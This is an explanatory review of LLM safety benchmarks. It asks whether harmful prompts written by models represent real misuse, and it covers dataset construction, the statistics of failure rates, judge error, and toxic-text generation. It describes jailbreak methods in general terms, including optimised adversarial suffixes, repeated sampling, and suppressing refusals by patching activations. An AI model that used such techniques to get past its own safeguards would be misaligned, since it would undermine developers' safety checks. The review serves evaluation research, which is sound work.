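# Do harmful prompts written by language models make safety benchmarks that represent real misuse?

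## What harmful seed prompts are and how language models write them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost any written request, so developers train them to refuse harmful ones, such as requests for malware or directions for making a weapon. To test this training, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how often it helps. A safety benchmark consists of such a list and a rule for scoring the answers.

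Since 2023, language models have increasingly written the harmful requests used in safety benchmarks. The worry is that a request a model writes on instruction may look little like one from a person who wants to do harm. People tend to confuse the complaint that a machine wrote the prompt with the complaint that the prompt is artificial. A prompt is artificial if its author made it up for a test and had no use for the answer, which is also true of prompts that researchers make up and type by hand.

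Take a mild example. A developer who wants to test for consumer deception starts from the request "Write ten fake customer reviews for my café." This is a *seed prompt*, a basic harmful request from which the developer builds a benchmark or further variants of the request, for instance the same thing in dialect. If a language model wrote it, it is also a *synthetic prompt*, and the model that wrote it is the *generator*. The developer sends the prompt to the *target model*, the one under test. A *judge model* then reads the answer and decides whether it is harmful. If 12 of 100 test prompts get a harmful answer, the *failure rate* is 12%. Many papers call this figure the attack success rate, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it in a form that comes to this:

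failure rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here N is the number of test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the target model's answer to prompt xᵢ, y is the harmful behaviour, and c is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

Much depends on c. Under HarmBench's rules, an answer counts as harmful if the model clearly tried, even if the code it wrote has errors. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score a refusal as zero and any other answer by how specific and convincing it is, so a vague answer scores low. Compared with human ratings, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated the harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model used as a judge can also refuse to grade an answer. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable verdict on only 73% of one weak model's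 answers to HarmBench.

A model's failure rate also depends on whether the tester sends the seed prompt alone or as part of an attack. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the AdvBench benchmark in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to test attacks. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of their seed prompts when they sent them alone. It complied with 46.9% of the same prompts when they added machine-optimised strings of characters and counted a success if any of several strings worked.

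### From a list of harms to a released benchmark

Developers of synthetic benchmarks usually list harms, write an instruction for the generator, run it in batches, remove duplicates, filter what is left and publish the result. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) document most of these steps in unusual detail in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. They wanted to know whether the documents make a model more likely to answer harmful questions, so they needed harmful questions whose answers were in known documents, and they used Wikipedia as the source.

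They started with the hazard list of AILuminate, an industry benchmark, and removed what did not suit an encyclopedia. They dropped privacy because Wikipedia should not contain private information. They also dropped copyright, specialised advice, and requests to compose harmful content. Twenty subcategories remained, from kidnapping to financial crime. The cuts make sense for the experiment, but they also exclude requests to write scam emails, which seem like an ordinary kind of misuse.

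Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions. Its instructions were to read one Wikipedia article at a time and decide whether the text contained specific information that could help someone cause harm. If it did, the model had to write a limited number of unsafe, realistic questions that were answerable from the article and phrased as something "a user would type unprompted". It also had to return severity ratings, the passages containing the answers, summaries of what an unsafe reply would contain, and a note on why a real user might ask each question. If in doubt, it had to reject the article.

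That note is the main check on realism, and the same model wrote both the note and the question. The procedure doesn't use any recorded requests from actual users.

The two researchers write little about duplicates. They instructed the model to prefer distinct questions to "filler variants", and a version label in the released data suggests that they removed duplicates. They filtered the questions with a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, which read each question in the final test set alongside its documents. They kept a question only if the intended article answered it at least in part and the merely related articles did not. The experiment needs this filter, but it doesn't test whether anyone would ask the question.

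The full release has 987 questions. Of these, 304 concern explosives, 135 cyberattacks, 8 biological weapons and 7 radiological weapons. These proportions reflect how much usable detail the generator found in Wikipedia, and there is no reason to expect people's requests to chatbots to have the same proportions. For their own tests, Indira Saravanan and Fraser cut the set to 346 questions, with at most 20 per subcategory. The cap keeps explosives from dominating, but the resulting mix is also arbitrary. Llama-3.1-8B was tested on the same 346 questions with and without the right article, and gave the accurate harmful answer 41.3% of the time with it and 6.4% of the time without it.

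Other developers involved people at different stages. For AdvBench, Zou and colleagues wrote some examples by hand and had Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model tuned not to refuse, add to them ten at a time. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used much more human labour. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus draft requests for 314 categories of risk, told the models to imitate people of different ages, backgrounds and language skills, and typically edited each prompt over two or three rounds. GPT-4o then helped to expand 1,873 base prompts into 5,694, and also served as the judge. The researchers acknowledge that using one model for both jobs could bias the result, but they found high agreement between its verdicts and human ones (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

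SSPBench Safety, from the Qatari research institute QCRI, is at the automated end of the range, with software that periodically regenerates the benchmark. A judge model scores each candidate prompt for clarity and specificity. The software then tries the candidates on a panel of models and discards those that every model refuses or every model answers. It also drops prompts that closely resemble public ones and keeps a minimum distance between selected prompts to avoid near-duplicates.

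Filters like these largely determine the failure rate before anyone runs the test. A developer who discards the prompts that every model refuses will report higher failure rates than one who leaves them in. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues instead kept only requests that the leading models already refused, which suits a benchmark for measuring attacks. Failure rates from either selection don't estimate how often real misusers get what they want.

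### Why developers let models do the writing

Real harmful requests are hard to collect because most people who use a chatbot want nothing harmful from it. Finding enough of them takes a very large log, and such logs mostly belong to the companies that run the chatbots. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, has one. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's first safety ranking for AI agents, the company drew 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. That is about four per thousand, but the true share could be higher because Arena picked the requests. A university group without its own chatbot has to rely on logs that others publish.

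Privacy and law also make real requests harder to collect. Recorded conversations can contain names, health details and other information that users never meant to publish. Possessing sexual material involving children is a crime in many countries, and researchers who collect real requests on that subject risk collecting the material too.

People can write harmful requests on purpose, but they are slow. Mazeika and colleagues argue that manual red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, scales poorly and cannot explore the full range of cases a model might meet. Zeng and colleagues compared three earlier benchmarks against 45 mid-level risk categories taken from laws and company policies, and found that the broadest benchmark covered only 32. A language model will readily write prompts for the other 13, whether or not anyone has ever made such requests, so generating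 prompts this way helps coverage more than realism.

### Who wrote the best-known sets

People wrote all or most of the prompts in some well-known safety benchmarks, including some that critics of synthetic prompts might cite first.

| Set | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|
| AdvBench | A model (Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored), continuing from examples by the researchers |
| HarmBench | The researchers, by hand, with a GPT-4 summary of company policies as a guide |
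| StrongREJECT | Mixed: the researchers, GPT-4 and a second model, plus prompts from earlier sets |
| SORRY-Bench | Mixed: requests from earlier sets and new ones, with people in the loop |
| AILuminate | Artificial prompts made for the test, none of them recorded from real malicious or vulnerable users |
| WildJailbreak | Models, using tactics that the researchers mined from real chat logs |
| ToxicChat | Real users of an online chatbot demo |

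Researchers designed the 510 behaviours in HarmBench themselves and made several passes to remove or alter requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. But they modelled 200 of the behaviours on older datasets, including AdvBench, so they were following a pattern that a language model had helped to set. If HarmBench shares AdvBench's faults of wording, a model's authorship cannot be the whole explanation.

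StrongREJECT is harder to classify because it mixes human-written and model-written prompts. About 70% of its 313 prompts were new, and models wrote some of those. Another 10% came from AdvBench and 10% from a second model-written set, so at least a fifth of the prompts are synthetic. Souly and colleagues nonetheless criticize model-written prompts as repetitive, ill-posed or unanswerable (24 of AdvBench's 520 are requests for bomb-making instructions). They add that human-written sets have similar problems, and cite one that includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have learned.

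MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the use of "artificial prompts", as opposed to prompts recorded from real malicious or vulnerable users, as one of AILuminate's limitations. This limitation would apply even if people had written every prompt.

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, gives the widest count of such datasets. It reviews 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 102 published from 2023 onwards, 21 consisted entirely of model-generated prompts or multiple-choice questions. People wrote 70 of the 144 by hand, and in most cases they were the researchers who published the dataset. Very few datasets contained natural conversations between users and models.

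The figure of 21 probably understates how far synthetic text had spread even then. It leaves out mixed cases such as CyberSecEval, whose developers used a Llama model to expand a small expert-written set of cyberattack requests to 1,000. Röttger and colleagues also found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones, so a dataset can contain synthetic prompts even if its developers didn't generate any.

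By late 2026 the famous names count for less in rankings of new models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched that testing firm's Safety Index on 1 December, lists five components: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and the firm's own AA-Safety-Adversarial. None of the seven sets in the table is there. Authorship among the five is as mixed as before. FORTRESS goes back to 500 prompts by human experts, as Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, describe, while CyberSecEval goes back to the Llama-expanded set of 2023. (The suffix appears to mark the firm's own versions, so the prompts may have changed since.)

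Testers tend to drop older sets once nearly every model passes them, which they call saturation. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped WildGuardTest, another collection of safety prompts, from a different index for this reason. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* lists results for 81 models on that set of 100 blunt requests and marks it as saturated. Kaiyom and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024, when they combined five older sets into HELM Safety and noticed how high the best models already scored. One response is to keep prompts private so that they stay out of training data, as Gray Swan's researchers do with the benchmarks they write for the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Newer benchmarks still reuse parts of older ones. For example, RAG-Safety-Bench is built on AILuminate's hazard list.

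### Four meanings of "representative"

Someone who says that a benchmark represents real misuse may be making any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

The claim may be about **content**, meaning that the benchmark covers the kinds of harm that real misuse involves. AIR-Bench is broad, with 314 categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. These categories reflect what rule-makers worry about, which may differ from what misusers do. Artificial Analysis doesn't claim that its Safety Index is broad, and restricted it to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use.

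A benchmark is representative in **form** if its requests have the wording, length and structure of real misusers' requests. "Write ten fake customer reviews for my café" states outright that the reviews are fake. A real café owner who wanted the same fake reviews might instead paste in the menu, mention the new terrace and ask for some reviews in different voices. Some evidence suggests that form affects results. Mazeika and colleagues found considerably higher failure rates on HarmBench requests that came with a passage of background text than on its plain ones, though the requests themselves also differed, so the background text may not explain all of the increase.

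**Frequency** means that each kind of request should make up the same share of the benchmark as it does of real misuse. A model's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in each category, weighted by the category's share of the prompts. Suppose a model fails on 40% of explosives questions and 10% of everything else. Its overall failure rate would be about 19% on the full RAG-Safety-Bench, where explosives make up 31% of the questions, and about 12% on the balanced version, where they make up 6%. Without knowing the proportions in real misuse, nobody can tell whether either figure is right for it.

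Finally, a benchmark may be **predictive**, meaning that its scores forecast failure rates in deployment, or at least the order in which models would rank there. The order is easier to forecast, and even odd-looking prompts might do it if the models that resist them also resist real misusers. But a benchmark could match real requests in content, form and frequency and still forecast failure rates poorly, because the deployed system has extra filters or because its users try more than once. Repeated attempts raised the failure rate in Arena's test of 15 downloadable models, which used requests from real conversations. 凤凰网科技 reports that the average was about 15% for a single run and 28.8% when Arena counted a failure in any of five runs of the same request.

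## What a test on unrepresentative prompts can prove

A failure rate describes how a model did on the prompts in the test, and applying it to the released model takes a further argument. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts, meaning how likely each possible request is to appear in the benchmark, and let P be the distribution of real requests. Depending on the claim, P may cover all deployment traffic (everything a released model receives) or only the harmful part of it. Let h(x) be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to request x, and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark estimates the average of h under Q, but people usually want the average under P.

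Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on Q puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P. The model's failures may all fall within a set of requests that is very rare in Q but makes up almost all of P. For instance, a model might refuse every one-sentence harmful request but comply whenever a long document comes with it. A benchmark of one-sentence prompts would then give a failure rate of 0%, however many prompts it had, while misusers who paste in long documents would nearly always succeed. A benchmark can also overstate the failure rate, if the model fails on odd prompts that no real user would send.

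Real models are unlikely to behave quite like that, but ruling it out requires an assumption that links P and Q, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the benchmark. Even a loose assumption helps. For example, if no request is more than ten times as common in reality as in the test, then the failure rate under P is at most ten times the rate under Q. But it is hard to find evidence for a limit of ten, or for any other limit.

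### Reweighting a score by real frequency

A tester who knows how P and Q differ can correct for the difference by giving each test result a weight:

failure rate under P = average over test prompts of [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

A request that is twice as common in reality as in the test counts double. The formula works only if Q(x) is above zero for every real request on which the model fails, because no weight can make up for a missing prompt. In practice, the test has to cover every kind of real request, because nobody knows in advance which ones the model will fail on.

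Few requests recur word for word, so testers usually reweight results by each category's share of real requests. In an invented benchmark, half the prompts belong to category A, where the model fails 1% of the time, and half to category B, where it fails 9% of the time, so the score is 5%. If real requests are 95% A and 5% B, the true failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 9% = 1.4%, less than a third of the score.

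Now suppose that a tenth of real requests are of a kind the benchmark leaves out, and that the rest split between A and B as before. A and B together contribute 0.9 × 1.4% = 1.26%. The missing kind contributes between 0% and 10%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.26% to 11.26%. Testing more prompts from A and B won't narrow that range. *RelLedger* (2026), a paper about information control in groups of AI agents, proves in general that, without further assumptions, the range is exactly as wide as the total weight of the untested cases.

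Some researchers use the test score to forecast the number of failures in deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for example, multiplies the failure rate in the test by the expected number of requests. In the invented example, this method would forecast 50,000 failures from a million harmful requests, but the true figure would be 14,000 if the benchmark leaves nothing out.

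Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, show how much the weights can matter with real data. They took refusal rates from AIR-Bench and multiplied the share of requests that a model did not refuse by each category's share of WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of AIR-Bench's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those on violence and extremism, which looks like much the same performance. But sexual content made up 5.93% of the WildChat queries and violence 0.79%. The estimated frequency of harmful answers therefore came to about 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence, nearly a tenfold difference. (The paper's main table mixes up some figures for these two categories. The ones here are from its appendix.)

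Yu and colleagues present this as an illustration and acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample of users. Another problem is that the calculation combines frequencies from real requests with failure rates on AIR-Bench's prompts, which models drafted and people edited. It works only if the model answers real requests for sexual content as readily as it answers AIR-Bench's, which seems doubtful without a check. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that small rewordings of a harmful query change the probability of a harmful answer, though estimates over many queries can approximate the risk on new queries.

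Weighting the categories can correct a benchmark that covers types of misuse in the wrong proportions, but not one whose prompts are worded differently from real requests. If it matters that a language model wrote the prompts, the wording is most likely where it matters, because a model could cover every category in the right proportion and still write requests unlike those of any real misuser. A researcher inventing prompts by hand could do the same.

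Weighting also makes an estimate less precise. Suppose one kind of request makes up 10% of real requests but only one prompt in a benchmark of 1,000. That prompt gets a weight of 100, so the answer to it can move the estimated failure rate by ten percentage points. Statisticians often cap large weights to avoid this, but the cap leaves some of the original bias in place. In a simulation in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026), raising the cap from 5 to 100 cut the bias from 0.153 to 0.047 but shrank the effective sample from about 52 observations to 4. Weighting works best when the benchmark is already fairly close to real use.

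Developers still publish pooled scores whose weights have no such basis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1, gives a single rate of harmless answers, 94.67%, for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. That rate depends on how many prompts each area and language happened to get. Most of the gap between this model and the earlier Claude Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances, so a test with fewer such requests would have shown a smaller gap.

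### How many prompts a clean result needs

Suppose now that the linking assumption holds and the test prompts are a fair sample of real requests. The number of prompts still limits what a clean result can prove. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

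upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, Kaur gets an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Passing all 520 is good evidence against a failure rate as high as 1%, because a model that fails that often would do so only about 0.5% of the time. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass them all 59.4% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and doing the same for a model with a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

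Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend benchmarks against the charge that they are close to worthless. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a test of 520 prompts with no failures favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14, while a single observed failure would favour the higher rate by a factor of 2. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same test result favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, so a single failure would be stronger evidence.

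These limits are more severe within individual categories. By the formula above, a model that refused all 8 of RAG-Safety-Bench's questions on biological weapons could still have a failure rate of up to 31% on questions of that kind.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, and many benchmarks contain families of prompts made from the same template or seed prompt. A model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others, so the tenth variant adds little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

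design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. In Kaur's examples, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25. With those design effects, 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 and 153 independent prompts, respectively. If the prompts within each family of 10 always got the same result, the 520 would be equivalent to only 52.

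Synthetic benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because a generator can turn one seed prompt into hundreds of variants with almost no effort, though people who work from a template also produce groups of related prompts. Kaur warns against putting the reduced sample size into the formula for the upper bound. The design effect is an approximation based on variance, while the exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. A model that includes the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial distribution, gives a more reliable bound.

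Several answers to the same prompt also form a family. Kaur cites the 2023 report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that can produce such an answer is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts, only about half of the answers failed. Users receive single answers, and Anthropic did not publish enough data to calculate the failure rate per answer.

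All these bounds apply to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that the text of AdvBench and HarmBench differs from ordinary chatbot traffic, but concedes that both sets could still be close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with.

### Whether the score measures harm

Adding more prompts doesn't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for using failure rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is more effective. The quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and the observed rates must be good estimates of those quantities (*measurement validity*).

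Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one on the same Llama 2 model. For the new attack, the study generated 392 answers to each prompt and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while for the older attack it generated only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so most of the gap could come from the number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered prompts from a different study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them.

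A test can be invalid because of its prompts or its judge. For prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the *goal distribution*, the harmful requests a tester cares about, from the prompts the tester actually uses. This is close to the distinction between P and Q, except that the tester chooses the goal distribution and may not want it to match real traffic.

Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 prompts that another research team had developed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of these without any attack, and with as many as 94% in some categories. These rates are less alarming given what the prompts ask for. One requests tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and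 was clearly allowed in two. A model that "fails" on such prompts may be doing what its developer wants. This problem with the prompts would be the same whether a person or a language model had written them.

The judge model adds its own errors:

expected score = t × true failure rate + f × (1 − true failure rate)

Here t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two models both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, yet one model scores 60% and the other 46%. This happens if t is 90% and f is 30% for the first model, and t is 76% and f is 16% for the second. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If f is 2%, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still score 2%.

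The line between harmful and harmless answers is also partly a choice. Anthropic says its grading for Fable 5.1 was deliberately conservative, and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose quantities that can support the intended comparison, check that complying with each prompt would be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. Three of these recommendations would apply to any safety benchmark. Checking the prompts is especially relevant to synthetic ones, because a generator may fill a category with prompts that involve no clear violation.

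Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and reached similar conclusions. They found that 79% rely on a pass or fail rate as their main or only metric, and 68% on isolated exchanges of one request and one answer. Several of their ten recommendations concern the step from Q to P:

- State which risks and deployment settings the benchmark leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 do this explicitly.
- Call the result an "observed frequency" and avoid "probability", which invites readers to generalise, and weight it by real frequency where possible.
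- Report the uncertainty, including uncertainty about how the score relates to deployment.
- Sample real conversations, and check synthetic data against actual patterns of use.

The others are to justify severity scales, define the harms and say whose values decide them, keep exact records of model versions and the instructions given to judges, draw on known failures of machine learning, search for unforeseen risks, and revise the benchmark with the people affected.

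Most of this advice is sound, but failure rates on a benchmark can be higher than those in deployment. Yu and colleagues' suggestion to treat benchmark rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and add a safety margin, as engineers do, is therefore too simple. In the invented example with categories A and B, the benchmark failure rate was 5% and the true rate was 1.4%. A benchmark full of hard prompts will often overestimate the true rate, and its developers may have intended it to.

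### When the benchmark is a stress test

Many developers design their benchmarks to test how a model handles rare and severe requests, not to resemble real traffic. A representative sample would be inefficient for this purpose because few of its prompts would be requests of that kind. If one harmful request in 10,000 concerned biological weapons, a representative benchmark of 1,000 harmful prompts would probably contain none.

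The case for giving category B a larger share of the benchmark is stronger if its failures are more severe. Suppose a failure in B does a hundred times as much damage as a failure in category A. Then B accounts for about 98% of the expected harm, although it makes up only 5% of requests, and giving it half the benchmark looks reasonable. A developer who argues this way needs a defensible scale of severity, but Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they examined distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 give a principled reason for the levels they use.

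The main safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are stress tests, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were handling badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic" and offers the scores as a guide to relative performance. In its earlier system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it was moving to harder tests because its models already scored close to the maximum on the older set.

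The newer tests consist of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, so by design they don't reflect how often different kinds of conversation occur. Replacing synthetic prompts with recorded user prompts wouldn't by itself make a failure rate representative.

How much a stress test proves depends on the claim. One reproducible example and a reliable judge are enough to show that a model *can* produce a certain harmful answer, even if the prompt doesn't represent real misuse. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism.

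Passing a stress test is harder to interpret. The tester has to assume that a model which resists the test prompts will also resist real misusers. Kaur adds that the test must separate safe models from unsafe ones. For example, if an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time, its failure raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a test informative. A pass on blunt prompts is also hardly evidence of safety if unsafe models refuse them too.

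A stress test can also yield a real-world failure rate if the tester knows how heavily it oversamples each kind of request. Engineers already use this approach. For example, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a rough model of the system to sample likely failures more often, then weights the results to get an unbiased estimate of the true failure probability. The weights must be known and bounded. For a safety benchmark, they depend on how often people make each kind of harmful request, which is usually unknown. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points to another limit, which is that a batch of practical size may miss some of the failures that matter, and reweighting can't account for failures that aren't in the sample.

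The more modest defence is that a test can misstate every rate and still rank the models correctly. This is true under some conditions. If one model has a lower failure rate than another on every kind of real request, it comes out ahead under any mixture of them. Otherwise the order can depend on the mixture. Here are the two invented categories again, with a second model added:

| | Failures on A | Failures on B | Benchmark score (half A, half B) | Rate in traffic (95% A, 5% B) |
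|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1% | 9% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Model Y | 3% | 5% | 4% | 3.1% |

Model Y does better than Model X on the benchmark but fails more than twice as often in traffic. Yu and colleagues write that weighting by real frequency preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a single category, where every model's rate is multiplied by the same number, but not for a total across categories.

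The way developers select hard prompts can also distort a ranking. For one set of tests, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to make earlier GPT models fail. Those models then did worse than GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI says one should expect. In an extreme case, two equally safe models would each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, independently of each other, and the developer would keep only the prompts that the older model failed. On those prompts, the older model would have a failure rate of 100% and the newer one 10%. OpenAI took half of its prompts from an attacker that had not supplied any training data for Astra, which guards against Astra having been trained on similar prompts. But both halves targeted the earlier models, so the comparison still puts them at a disadvantage. A fair ranking needs prompts chosen without regard to which of the compared models fail on them.

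A test also needs to use the right version of each system. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot), Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless rate of the five Claude models in Anthropic's comparison. With the instructions used on the claude.ai website, it scored 99.53%, within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best of the four models tested there. Both tests covered the same policy areas and languages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that simulations based on real traffic were better than difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common after release.

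## How harmful text written by models differs from text written by people

Reweighting a benchmark can't correct for prompts that are worded unlike real requests, so it matters whether models write about harm differently from people. There is a fair amount of evidence that they do, but most of it concerns *toxic text* (insults, hate speech and other abuse), which researchers generate to train software that detects abuse or rewrites it politely. Very little concerns requests for harmful help. An insult is harmful because of its wording, but someone can ask politely for a forged invoice, so findings about the insults a model uses apply to benchmark prompts only by analogy.

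### Refusal and softening

Safety training can prevent a model from writing the harmful text a test needs. In *ToxiLab* (2024), researchers asked open models from six families to write hate speech and hostile political text for training a moderation filter. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model produced usable political text at least 85% of the time, but usable hate speech at most 10% of the time. Gemma refused to write any hate speech, while Mistral produced usable text of both kinds at least 85% of the time. Similarly, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) found in *The Parrot Dilemma* that Llama 2 produced no offensive text in Danish.

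A developer who kept only the prompts such a model agreed to write would have few in the categories where the model was most cautious. These were early models. Safety-trained models can now write harmful prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the questions in RAG-Safety-Bench. But it was told to reject an article when in doubt, so caution may have shaped that set too.

A generator that doesn't refuse might still write milder text than the developer asked for. This is harder to notice than a refusal, and much less well established. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) trained hate speech classifiers on half of the human-written training data and filled the gap with generated text. With text from GPT-4o, one type of classifier scored 43.9 out of 100 on the hateful categories, averaged over four datasets. It scored 44.0 with only the human-written half and 46.4 with all the human-written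 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training made the generated text fluent but "semantically neutral or diluted".

Li and colleagues report toxicity scores for text from their own system and an older one, but not for text from GPT-4o or the other language models. Mistral, which has little moderation, did only slightly better than GPT-4o (44.4 to 45.5, depending on the method), and they attribute this to a general politeness learned in training. If models with and without strict safety training both give weak results, safety training may not be the cause.

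*ToxiLab* reports nearly the opposite fault, that models wrote "overly blunt or obvious harmful statements", but it gives no measurement either. One of its generators did produce the line "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite."

Some of the bluntness in model-written requests comes from the developer's instructions, and a person given the same instructions would write short, blunt prompts too. *SSP-Bench* (2026), one of the few sources here that deals with actual test requests, tells its generator to phrase requests directly, without role-play or hypothetical framing, in one to three sentences and under 500 characters. Its stated reason is that "Real users type concise requests, not essays."

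### Generators with weakened safety training

Developers can avoid refusals by choosing a generator without much safety training, as Zou and colleagues did for AdvBench. They can also train a generator further on harmful text, which *ToxiLab* tried with Mistral. *ToxiLab* evaluated the generated text by training a moderation filter on it and measuring the filter's F1 score on held-out data. An F1 score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

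| Text used to train the filter | Hate speech | Sexual content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original Mistral | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.560 |
| From Mistral fine-tuned on that category alone | 0.540–0.590 | 0.587–0.755 | not reported |
| From Mistral fine-tuned on hate, violence and sexual content | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.541 |
| The same mixture plus examples written by GPT | 0.667 | 0.802 | 0.788 |

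(The ranges cover different lengths of training. The last two rows are for the longest.)

Fine-tuning helped a great deal with sexual content, but it made the hate speech less useful when the researchers trained on hate speech alone. The mixture did not include self-harm, and at that length of training the filter did slightly worse on self-harm than with the original Mistral. Adding text written by GPT fixed this, which suggests that the missing category mattered more than whether a person had written the examples.

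*ToxiLab* describes the fine-tuned output as more varied and realistic, but it cites only these filter scores as evidence, and they measure usefulness, not variety. Fine-tuning also introduced new faults, including duplicates and sentences repeated several times. It took 3,000 harmful examples, so it is mainly an option for developers who already have the kind of text they want to generate.

It is not known whether removing a model's safety training distorts its writing. Testing this would require comparing harmful text from the same model before and after the removal, but the original model may refuse to write it. The next study lacks this comparison because all its generators had their refusals suppressed.

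### The toxic-text study

In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) asked whether synthetic toxic text could replace human-written toxic text in training a detoxification model, which rewrites abusive sentences in neutral language. Such a model learns from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. In the human-written dataset, ParaDetox, people rewrote toxic sentences as neutral ones. Pletenev and colleagues instead had five models write toxic versions of neutral sentences from ParaDetox and of negative reviews from another dataset, SST-2.

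The researchers patched the generators' internal activations to stop them refusing, and used a sampling method meant to make output more varied. They then trained the same small model, BART-large, on each set of pairs and tested it on human-written toxic sentences from ParaDetox. The joint score combines measures of whether the rewrite is non-toxic, keeps the meaning and reads fluently.

| Source of neutral text | Writer of toxic text | Joint score | Distinct insults in training data | Distinct insults left after detoxification |
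|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | People | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B | 0.434 | 342 | 45 |
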